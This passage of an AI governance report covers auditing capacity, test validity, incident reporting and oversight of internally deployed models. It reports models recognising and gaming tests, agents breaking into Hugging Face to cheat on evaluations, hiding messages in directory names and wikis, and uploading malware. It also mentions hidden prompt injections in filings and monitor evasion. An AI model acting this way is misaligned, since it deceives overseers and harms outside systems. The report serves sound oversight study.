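Deeper access also creates risks. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, point out that an auditor's findings may show criminals how to misuse a model, and that test questions could leak into the next model's training data. They suggest requiring security clearances for people who examine the internals of highly capable models.

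### Why a passed test is weak evidence

In 2015, investigators discovered that Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected laboratory emissions tests. The cars ran cleanly during the tests and emitted far more on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

Several experiments in 2025 found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that recognition, some models behaved worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use.

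A short calculation shows how much this can weaken a test. Suppose a regulator believes there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one passes 30% of the time if it does not recognise the test. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 7%

If a dangerous model recognises half of all tests and always behaves well in them, it passes 65% of the time, and a model that passes has about a 15% chance of being dangerous. If it recognises every test, that chance is about 21%, so the regulator learns nothing useful from a pass. A failure would still be strong evidence of danger, since models have little reason to pretend to be dangerous.

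Spending too little on a test can also make a model look safer than it is. *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (MLex, 2026) reports the UK institute's warning that developers and policymakers should consider how much computing power a test used when they interpret its estimate of a model's cyber risk. A model that fails to break into a computer with $100 worth of attempts may succeed with $10,000 worth, so anyone reading a certificate needs to know the test's budget.

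Scores can also be too high. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to cheat on their own evaluation. An auditor could easily miss such cheating with only a table of results, but might notice it in the logs.

Auditors can make tests harder for an AI system to recognise by building them from real conversations, and they can keep checking the system after release. Both require usage data, which auditors do not have if they can only ask the system questions and read its answers.

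### How many people governments have

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to Stan. Other counts are slightly higher. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the whole office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a *New York Times* figure of about 40 for the same unit.

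A second unit handles regulation and compliance. The two units together had 71 people in the summer of 2026, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also supports their work.

Even 111 people would be well below what some critics consider necessary. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the two units needed at least 200. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Digital Omnibus has since expanded the office's work to include supervising AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and those inside very large online platforms.

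Pay is one obstacle to hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Recruitment took several months, during which some candidates accepted other jobs. Staff must also be EU citizens, which excludes many of the world's specialists, and the office faces political pressure to balance nationalities.

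The UK institute has fewer of these restrictions. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs and pay more than the civil service usually does, though less than private companies. In August 2025, it had about 250 staff, roughly 90 of them technical. It began with £100 million (about $135 million), compared with €46.5 million (about $55 million) for the AI Office. Transformer reports that at least two people moved from the AI Office to the institute in 2025.

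By March 2026, the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 of the most advanced models, according to its parent department's annual report (DSIT, 2026). The institute also publishes Inspect, free software for testing models, so smaller governments can use its methods without writing their own programs.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, less than a tenth of the British institute's initial funding.

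National authorities in the EU have a different problem, because governments have divided the work among many offices. The Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* lists 13 competent authorities in Ireland, as well as four notifying authorities and nine bodies that protect fundamental rights. A regulator that already knows banks or medical devices is well placed to understand the AI used in them. But if each of the 13 competent authorities needs even two people who can examine a model, Ireland has to find 26, unless the authorities share staff. Ireland is creating a central AI office to help them, but in May 2026 the office had a skeleton staff, and the legislation that would give it a legal basis was still in preparation.

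epicenter.works, a digital rights group, warns that delays like this leave gaps in enforcement across the EU. The postponement of the rules for high-risk systems gives these authorities more time, but they will still have to recruit the same kind of specialist as everybody else. For some high-risk systems, private or public organisations called notified bodies will examine the documentation and test the system before sale. A national government must first judge whether each of these organisations is competent, which itself takes expertise.

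### Access by law and access by agreement

| Body | Main basis for access to private models | Public figures for staff or money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Law, since August 2026 | 71 people in the two main units, and about 40 more posts planned |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | More than 100 technical staff |
| US CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 |
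| Ireland's AI office | Legislation in preparation in May 2026 | A skeleton staff |

Britain's AI Security Institute can't compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider it highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. They also think its position is under threat because it depends on the companies' goodwill. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

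Voluntary access has advantages. A company may speak more freely to testers who can't fine it, especially if they can find security faults that its own engineers missed. It may also give them access before release, when the model is easiest to change. The AI Office's powers are less certain at that stage.

An AI company decides which version of its model testers see, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. If a tester publishes an embarrassing result, the company can give that tester less time with the next model. Even if no company does this, the possibility may influence what testers write.

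American arrangements are similar. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US institute test their models before and after release. A government can test models with published weights without such an agreement. In 2025 CAISI evaluated several from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but it had no right to the company's training records.

Companies and agencies in Europe also use informal arrangements. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model before the AI Office's powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández. In its guidelines, the Commission says it will place more trust in companies that signed the Code of Practice and send more information requests to those that did not. This saves staff time, but a signature is a poor guide to whether a company's model needs checking.

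### Which tasks other industries leave to private auditors

Stein and colleagues looked at nine existing auditing regimes to see who develops the audit method, who collects the evidence and who judges it. Eight are American: aviation safety, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms.

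In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, while officials check the auditors. Accounting also relies largely on private firms. Public bodies tend to do more themselves when failures could seriously harm outsiders, the risks are uncertain, checking is expensive and the evidence is sensitive. They also do more in industries with a few large companies, where there are fewer audits to carry out.

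Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests that require inside access and concern critical risks, such as those to national security. Under public supervision, private auditors could check a company's management and much of its security, and run standard black-box tests. Benchmarks suit private auditors because every model gets the same questions, so two auditors should get similar results.

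To estimate staffing, the study scaled each American agency's workforce to an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue, its estimate for the United States in 2024.

| Regime | Current public auditing staff | Scaled to the AI industry | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
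| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Securities | 30 | Under 30 | 0–20% |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | 20–40% |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% |

They conclude that a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of public auditors if AI resembles the more dangerous industries. They rightly call these figures rough approximations. The nuclear estimate multiplies a team of 40 by at least 31, so a small change in the assumed size of the nuclear cybersecurity industry would change it by hundreds of people. Revenue is also a poor measure of the work, since a developer's models take no longer to test if it doubles its prices.

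The study's comparison of AI with other industries is also uncertain. It scored industries from 1 to 3 on factors such as potential harm and the cost of checking. Company accounts averaged 1.43, securities 1.5 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, while advanced AI could fall anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. Someone who expects modest harms could therefore use the same method to defend a small agency.

Counting tasks gives a more direct estimate of the staff needed. Stein and colleagues assume that investigating a single threat may take up to a dozen auditors. The EU asks providers of systemic-risk models to address chemical, biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and threats to fundamental rights. With twelve auditors for each of these four areas, one model could require up to 48 people, and the evaluation unit has 36. The unit can reuse its tests on other models and hire outside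 evaluators, but it probably could not examine every leading model in depth at once.

The nine cases show what governments do, but not whether it works. Even in aviation, the US regulator lets manufacturers' employees carry out many certification tasks on its behalf. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, congressional investigators concluded that the regulator had delegated too much to Boeing.

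### When the audited company pays

Private auditors can pay higher salaries than a ministry and hire quickly when the number of models grows. They can also spread the cost of developing a test over many customers. But if developers choose and pay their own auditors, a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities the banks were selling. Moody's gave its highest rating to thousands of mortgage securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them. Honest errors about house prices were part of the reason, but a bank that disliked one agency's method could also take its business to another.

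Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The experiment, published in 2013, covered 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

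Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. The new system made them about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, and the factories then reduced their emissions. The new system changed several things at once, so nobody can be sure which mattered most. A government could copy the arrangement for AI by charging developers a fee and choosing the auditors itself. The repeated measurements would be harder to copy, because a second auditor can repeat a test only if the developer has kept the same version of the model.

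In 2022, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed an oversight board that would accredit AI auditors and check their work. The United States already has a similar board for accounting, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million in 2000 for auditing the company and $27 million for other services, including consulting. The accounting board inspects samples of accounting firms' audits and can punish firms that do poor work.

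In its 2024 inspections, the accounting board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits it inspected. The board deliberately selects some riskier audits, so the rate for all audits may be lower. A similar board for AI would probably find serious faults too, and publishing those faults would give companies a reason to demand better audits. But the accounting board employs hundreds of people, while Stein and colleagues' table lists "under 30" for accounting. Supervising private auditors may therefore save a government fewer staff than the table suggests.

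### Letting private regulators compete

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", which would give private firms a larger role. The government would set a target, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license private regulators that showed they could meet it. Each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would design their own rules and tests, and the government would revoke the licences of those that missed the target.

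A private regulator in this system would have an incentive to develop cheaper and better tests, because better tests at lower prices would attract customers. It could also work in several countries, which a national agency can't easily do. Officials would have to understand a handful of regulators instead of every model.

Hadfield and Clark accept that companies might look for the most lenient regulator, and rely on the government to prevent this by checking results. The proposal therefore works best for harms that are common enough to count. Officials could sample a chatbot's medical answers and see whether one regulator's customers made more mistakes than another's. A catastrophe that has never happened leaves no results to sample, so officials would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which would require much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

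The small number of leading developers is another difficulty. A private regulator might be reluctant to upset its largest customer if that customer provided a quarter of its income, even if the government supervised the regulator. Assigning customers to regulators would reduce this pressure, but it would also remove much of the competition between them.

A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed a related system in which certification by a licensed private body would have given developers some protection in court. Legislators did not pass it that year. This protection would have been a weaker incentive than a legal duty, since a developer that wasn't worried about lawsuits could have skipped certification.

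### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023, New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, which requires private audits of AI tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

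The audit mainly compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 800 women, the selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, and the women's "impact ratio" is 22.5/30, or 0.75. Auditors must make similar calculations for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race. They do not have to examine age or disability, or whether the tool selects people who are good at the job.

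The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Federal guidance has long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. An employer with a low ratio may be reluctant to publish it, since a rejected applicant could use it as evidence.

Researchers led by Lucas Wright had student investigators look for these documents on the websites of 391 employers, and reported in a 2024 paper that they found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others could have decided that the law did not cover it because a manager made the final decision. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output outweighs each of the other criteria, replaces them or can overrule them. Employers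 make this judgement privately and do not have to file it anywhere. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because a missing audit does not show whether an employer broke the law.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants who get a rejection email usually can't tell whether software produced it. The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reported in December 2025 that the department had received only two complaints in about two years. His auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls were not directed to the department.

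The department had also checked 32 companies itself and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They examined much the same public information more thoroughly, with no special access to the software, so the department needed better checks and more technical advice before new powers.

The fines may have been large enough to deter employers. They start at $500 and can reach $1,500 for later violations, and each day of use counts separately. An employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 working days could owe about $374,000. But the department found so few violations that few employers had reason to expect such a fine.

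Two fairly simple changes could have made the law work better. If it had required every large employer to file a statement about whether it used such a tool, officials could have distinguished companies that claimed an exemption from those that ignored the law, and then checked a random sample of the statements. If it had also required employers to send their audits to the department, nobody would have needed to search hundreds of websites.

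### Using AI to read filings and logs

AI could let a small agency examine much more material. A model can compare a long technical file with a developer's public statements, look for contradictions, or sort through millions of log entries. It can also run tests, including long conversations designed to make another model misbehave.

There is good evidence that software can help officials decide what to inspect. In 2018, Miyuki Hino and colleagues estimated that American regulators could uncover up to seven times as many water pollution violations if they used machine learning to choose which facilities to inspect. That estimate is based on past records, and facilities might change their behaviour once they understood how the agency chose. Software can also select unfairly. A 2023 study found that American tax authorities audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, largely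 because of how their computer programs selected returns.

Evidence that AI helps staff read documents is more mixed. The US Food and Drug Administration introduced an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. During an earlier AI trial at the agency, one official reported finishing tasks in minutes that used to take three days. But some staff told CNN that Elsa had invented studies. A reviewer can easily catch an invented study by looking it up, though checking every reference uses some of the time saved. It is harder to notice when the software leaves out an important passage, because the reviewer has no reason to look for it.

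In 2025, Anthropic also tested AI agents as auditors, giving them a version of the hidden-objective problem that its human teams had faced. A single agent found the cause in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the results of many investigations, the rate rose to 42%. Newer models would probably do better, but the models they have to audit have also improved.

Searching logs creates a lot of work for people even when the software is accurate. Suppose a developer hands over 10 million entries, of which ten record a serious problem. A model that catches 90% of problems and wrongly flags one harmless entry in a thousand would find nine of the ten and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Checking those at five minutes each would take one person about five months. A second model could remove most of the false alarms, but it may make the same mistakes as the first, particularly if the same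 company built both.

Developers could also write their filings to pass the software's review. A document can contain hidden text that instructs an AI model to ignore a problem, and a company with access to the same model as the regulator could keep rewording its answers until the model no longer flagged them. The regulator may also have to rent that model from a company it supervises, and send that company its rivals' confidential files. Running a model with published weights on government computers would protect the files, but such models are usually some months behind the best private ones.

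An agency can measure these errors by having its own experts read a random sample of the documents that the software marked as harmless. If they read 300 and find no serious omission, the 3/n rule means the software probably missed one in fewer than 1% of all the documents it marked as harmless. The experts have to be able to recognise an omission, so an agency that used AI instead of hiring experts would have no reliable way to check how well the AI worked.

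## How do governments learn of failures and of models used only inside companies?

Many of the duties described so far begin when a developer puts a model on the market. The main model behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was never on the market. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as a research model that the company began training in May and June for internal use only. On 12 May, during training, an agent (a model working through a task on its own) left a note on a company server asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had set up the agents to work separately, but they began using the server as a message board, and by the end of the month at least one had used it to reach the internet.

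A model can also do important work before customers see it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists "privileged tasks" that developers give internal models, such as generating training data, testing other models, doing safety research and maintaining the company's computers. A faulty or compromised model doing one of these tasks could put security holes into the company's code or spoil the training data of its successor. The successor might then be released to the public with a fault that came from a model regulators did not know about.

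The developer also chooses when to release a model. If release triggers tests and paperwork, a company with a worrying model can postpone the release and keep using the model internally.

### What developers must disclose about internal use

California's SB 53 deals with internal use most directly. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In the EU, developers that follow the Code of Practice give the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model, including how they have used it to develop or evaluate other models. But this report is due around the time of release, so the AI Office may never receive one for a model used only inside the company. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what information about internal use developers should give.

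The US federal government's access to models is also tied to their release. TechTimes' *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* (2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 created a 30-day window for officials to examine new models before release, but did not require companies to report incidents. Leading companies agreed to a voluntary framework in August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish it, so outsiders can't look up which models it covers.

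Charnock and colleagues propose a set of questions for developers:

- How long do internal models work without a human steering them: seconds, hours or days?
- What share of the changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- Who has access to the models, and which uses does the company forbid?
- Has anyone tested whether a model can fool the systems that monitor it?
- How do the models score on tests of AI research and programming? (Developers could report this after each major update, or every 90 days if that is sooner.)

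The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted outsiders would get the details. This makes sense because publishing the full answers could reveal a coming model to rivals or help a misaligned model evade its monitors. The share of changes that humans review is probably the most useful item, since an inspector could check it against the company's records of who approved each change.

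The answers would still be limited by what the company's managers know. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. An honest summary of internal risks written at the end of June could have left out the message board.

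Outsiders may find more by testing safeguards than by reading about them. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

### What companies must report, and how quickly

In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own rules.

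| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for systemic-risk models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| EU rules for high-risk systems (postponed to December 2027) | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 in the gravest cases |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
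| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

The Code of Practice gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, counting from when the developer learns that its model was involved. To encourage early reports, the European Commission states in its reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

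A deadline applies only if the event counts as an incident. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the AI Act's definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, and it is debatable whether copying test answers from a company's servers is serious harm to property. The Code of Practice explicitly mentions cyberattacks, but it is voluntary.

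California's definition is narrower in most respects. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or from loss of control. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A regulator might invoke this last provision against OpenAI, whose agents hid messages in directory names, but the company could dispute almost every element of it.

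None of these definitions clearly covers a near miss. As far as OpenAI knew in May, its agents had broken internal rules without harming anyone outside the company. That was OpenAI's best warning, and probably no law required it to tell anyone.

The European Commission wants incident reports to work as an early warning system, according to its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which concerns high-risk systems. A short notice that a model has escaped its test environment would serve that purpose better than a detailed report after someone has been hurt.

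### How the incidents of 2026 reached governments

| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | When it told a government | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | From 12 May inside OpenAI, and from 11 July at Hugging Face | Partly in late May, and fully on 20 July | Probably 20 or 21 July (EU) | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI and RubyGems | May | Unclear | No formal report to the EU by 18 September | 11 September, from outside researchers |
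| OpenAI and a wiki in Graz, Austria | Unclear | Reportedly weeks before 5 September | Disputed | By 5 September |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | June | Unclear | September (Australia) | No later than October |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | After 23 July | Before 30 July (EU) | 30 July |

Hugging Face detected the breach before OpenAI did. On 16 July, it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had already told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

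Accounts differ on how the EU found out. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the case from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But a Commission official had said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic informed it of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to Foo (2026) of Reuters. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also states that OpenAI reported the case to the AI Office.

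The evidence therefore suggests that the Commission learned from OpenAI's notice rather than its blog. The Commission had some interest in appearing well informed, but nobody has produced evidence against its account. Benifei's complaint is still partly justified. OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July and published its post on 21 July, so the Commission knew at most a day before the public. Members of Parliament may well have learned from the blog like everyone else.

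If the deadline ran from 20 July, OpenAI easily met the Code's five-day limit. Reporting was less orderly in the other cases. In September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry from which programmers download software, in May, partly by trying to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. The AI Office knew about the case by 18 September but had received no formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly.

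The wiki in Graz was another site that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it, but Euractiv later wrote that the company had not filed one. The Commission declined to give the date the report arrived, which was needed to judge whether OpenAI had acted without undue delay.

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A delay of at least two months would have missed every fixed deadline in the table above, if the incident had counted as reportable and OpenAI had known about it. Australian privacy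 law generally requires the organisation holding the data to report a breach, but that organisation may not have noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic found its cases by searching old records. After OpenAI's disclosure, it stopped its cybersecurity tests and reviewed 141,006 past test runs, according to TechTimes. In six of those runs, Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, which Anthropic notified on 27 July. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious program to a public software registry, and 15 computers ran it before the registry removed it about an hour later. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

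The earliest of these cases dated from April and went undiscovered for about three months. It might have stayed undiscovered if OpenAI had told only the AI Office about Hugging Face. A public report can inform officials as well as a confidential one does, and it also gives other developers a reason to check their own records.

Companies' first reports may also need correcting. OpenAI (2026) first called the unreleased model "pre-release", then said a week later that it had never intended to release it. In July, Anthropic described its first three cases as mainly operational failures. In September, it concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had also been misaligned, because they had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real. A regulator that stopped investigating after the first report would have missed this later finding.

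### Does the AI Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting duty because the AI Act exempts research and testing before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, likewise told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny.

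A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission also told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each case separately.

The second argument reaches much further, because it could cover a model that never escapes. The Act's preamble gives this argument some support. It states that the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes training data for a commercial chatbot could fail to meet those conditions. Courts have not yet ruled on either argument.

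Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face incident, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. OpenAI's August account confirms that Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The exemption for testing covers only the period before a model goes on the market, so it would not apply to Sol even if OpenAI was only testing the model at the time.

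This looks like the Commission's strongest argument, but it depends partly on luck. If only the internal model had taken part, the Commission would have had to rely on one of its untested arguments. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) similarly concludes that the Hugging Face case was reportable but that future cases may not be.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case judgement does not give companies enough legal certainty. Küsters suggests that the Commission explain how to report incidents that occur in pre-release tests, either in guidance or in the Code of Practice. This could bring in reports quickly, but guidance cannot remove an exemption from the Act. If a court read the exemption broadly, legislators would have to amend the Act.

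Even a clear duty to report failures covers only those a company notices. Developers increasingly use software to read their models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Küsters points out that finding such a sign in one known case is much easier than raising a useful alarm across millions of runs. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, but the investigation began with an alarm about unusual use of login credentials.

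### Employees, customers, victims and researchers

Officials can learn of problems without waiting for the developer to report them. According to 高, the AI Office has set up a channel for complaints from any person or organisation, another for businesses that build on a general-purpose model, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers.

Governments can learn different things from each of these sources. A business that builds on a model can notice that the documentation is wrong or that the model's behaviour has changed, but it cannot observe models the developer has not released. A victim such as Hugging Face may detect an attack without knowing who is behind it. Researchers can find traces that agents leave on public websites, as they did with RubyGems. Employees are usually the only people outside management who know what an unreleased model has been doing.

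Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that employees are a useful source of information. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with 17% of detections, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the financial markets regulator. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees accounted for 41%. Many employees of AI companies have a financial reason not to report, because they own shares in the company they would be reporting.

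California's whistleblower protections mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only maintains servers might not qualify, though OpenAI's first serious disruption was a server failure. California must also give the public a way to report incidents to the state.

Public databases help officials compare cases but seldom reveal new ones. The OECD's monitor sorts reported AI incidents and hazards, and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is its entry for the July break-in. The entry is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI published its account, and its summary is labelled "AI generated".

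### What aviation does differently

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In May 2026, OpenAI's warning did not reach the right people even within the company.

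The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly because of that crash. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports of mistakes and near misses to the space agency NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes the names before sharing the lessons. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents, which separate investigators examine.

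There is good evidence that this kind of protection produces more reports. Denmark passed a law in 2001 that made reporting compulsory but confidential and largely free of punishment. Its air traffic control service received 15 reports in the year before the new system and 980 in its first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) by the Global Aviation Information Network. It is harder to show how many crashes such systems prevent, because American airliners also had to carry alarms that warn of approaching ground from the mid-1970s, and training and navigation improved.

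An AI version would need changes. Aviation has many thousands of pilots, so NASA can make a report anonymous by removing a few details. AI has a dozen leading developers, so a description of an unusual incident could easily identify the company, and perhaps the team. Protecting individual engineers who report a mistake might work better than giving companies immunity, because a company with immunity could report a risky practice, avoid the fine and continue the practice.

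AI also lacks independent investigators like aviation's. Küsters notes that aviation investigators also examine accidents on test flights, so they can investigate an aircraft before it goes on sale. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face case under an agreement with OpenAI. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and allow deeper investigations of the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A government could give investigators a legal right to the logs, so their access would not depend on the company's consent.

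### Watching a model after release

When people use a model through an app or an API, their requests pass through computers that the developer or a cloud firm controls. The developer can often see what users ask, how the model answers, which outside tools it uses and when a safety filter intervenes. It also knows which version of the model was running. Governments have almost none of this information unless they ask for it.

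Officials looking for rare dangers could ask a developer how many cases its filters flagged, what the company did about them and how often the filters miss something. The filters can check every conversation, whereas officials reading a random sample would probably miss the rare cases. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a model each day and 1,000 of them involve a serious attempt at a cyberattack. An inspector who read 10,000 random conversations would have less than a 10% chance of seeing any of the attempts.

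A rise in flagged attacks could mean that more people are misusing the model, that more people are using it overall, or that the filter has improved. To tell which, officials would need to know the total amount of use and the date of every change to the filter.

A government could also order a targeted search. If one company discovered that its agents had been using public websites as message boards, the AI Office could ask the others to search their logs for the same behaviour and return only the matching records, not everyone's conversations. A company can do this quickly. Anthropic published the results of its review a week after starting the search. But the search only works if the company has kept its logs, and some business customers have contracts under which the developer does not store their requests.

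None of this works when people run a model with published weights (an open-weight model) on their own computers. The developer receives no requests to count, cannot update the filters and may not know who has a copy. Websites that distribute the model can count downloads, and cloud firms know who rents their computers, but neither can see what happens on a private machine. Officials can still test the original weights, though users may have changed their copies.

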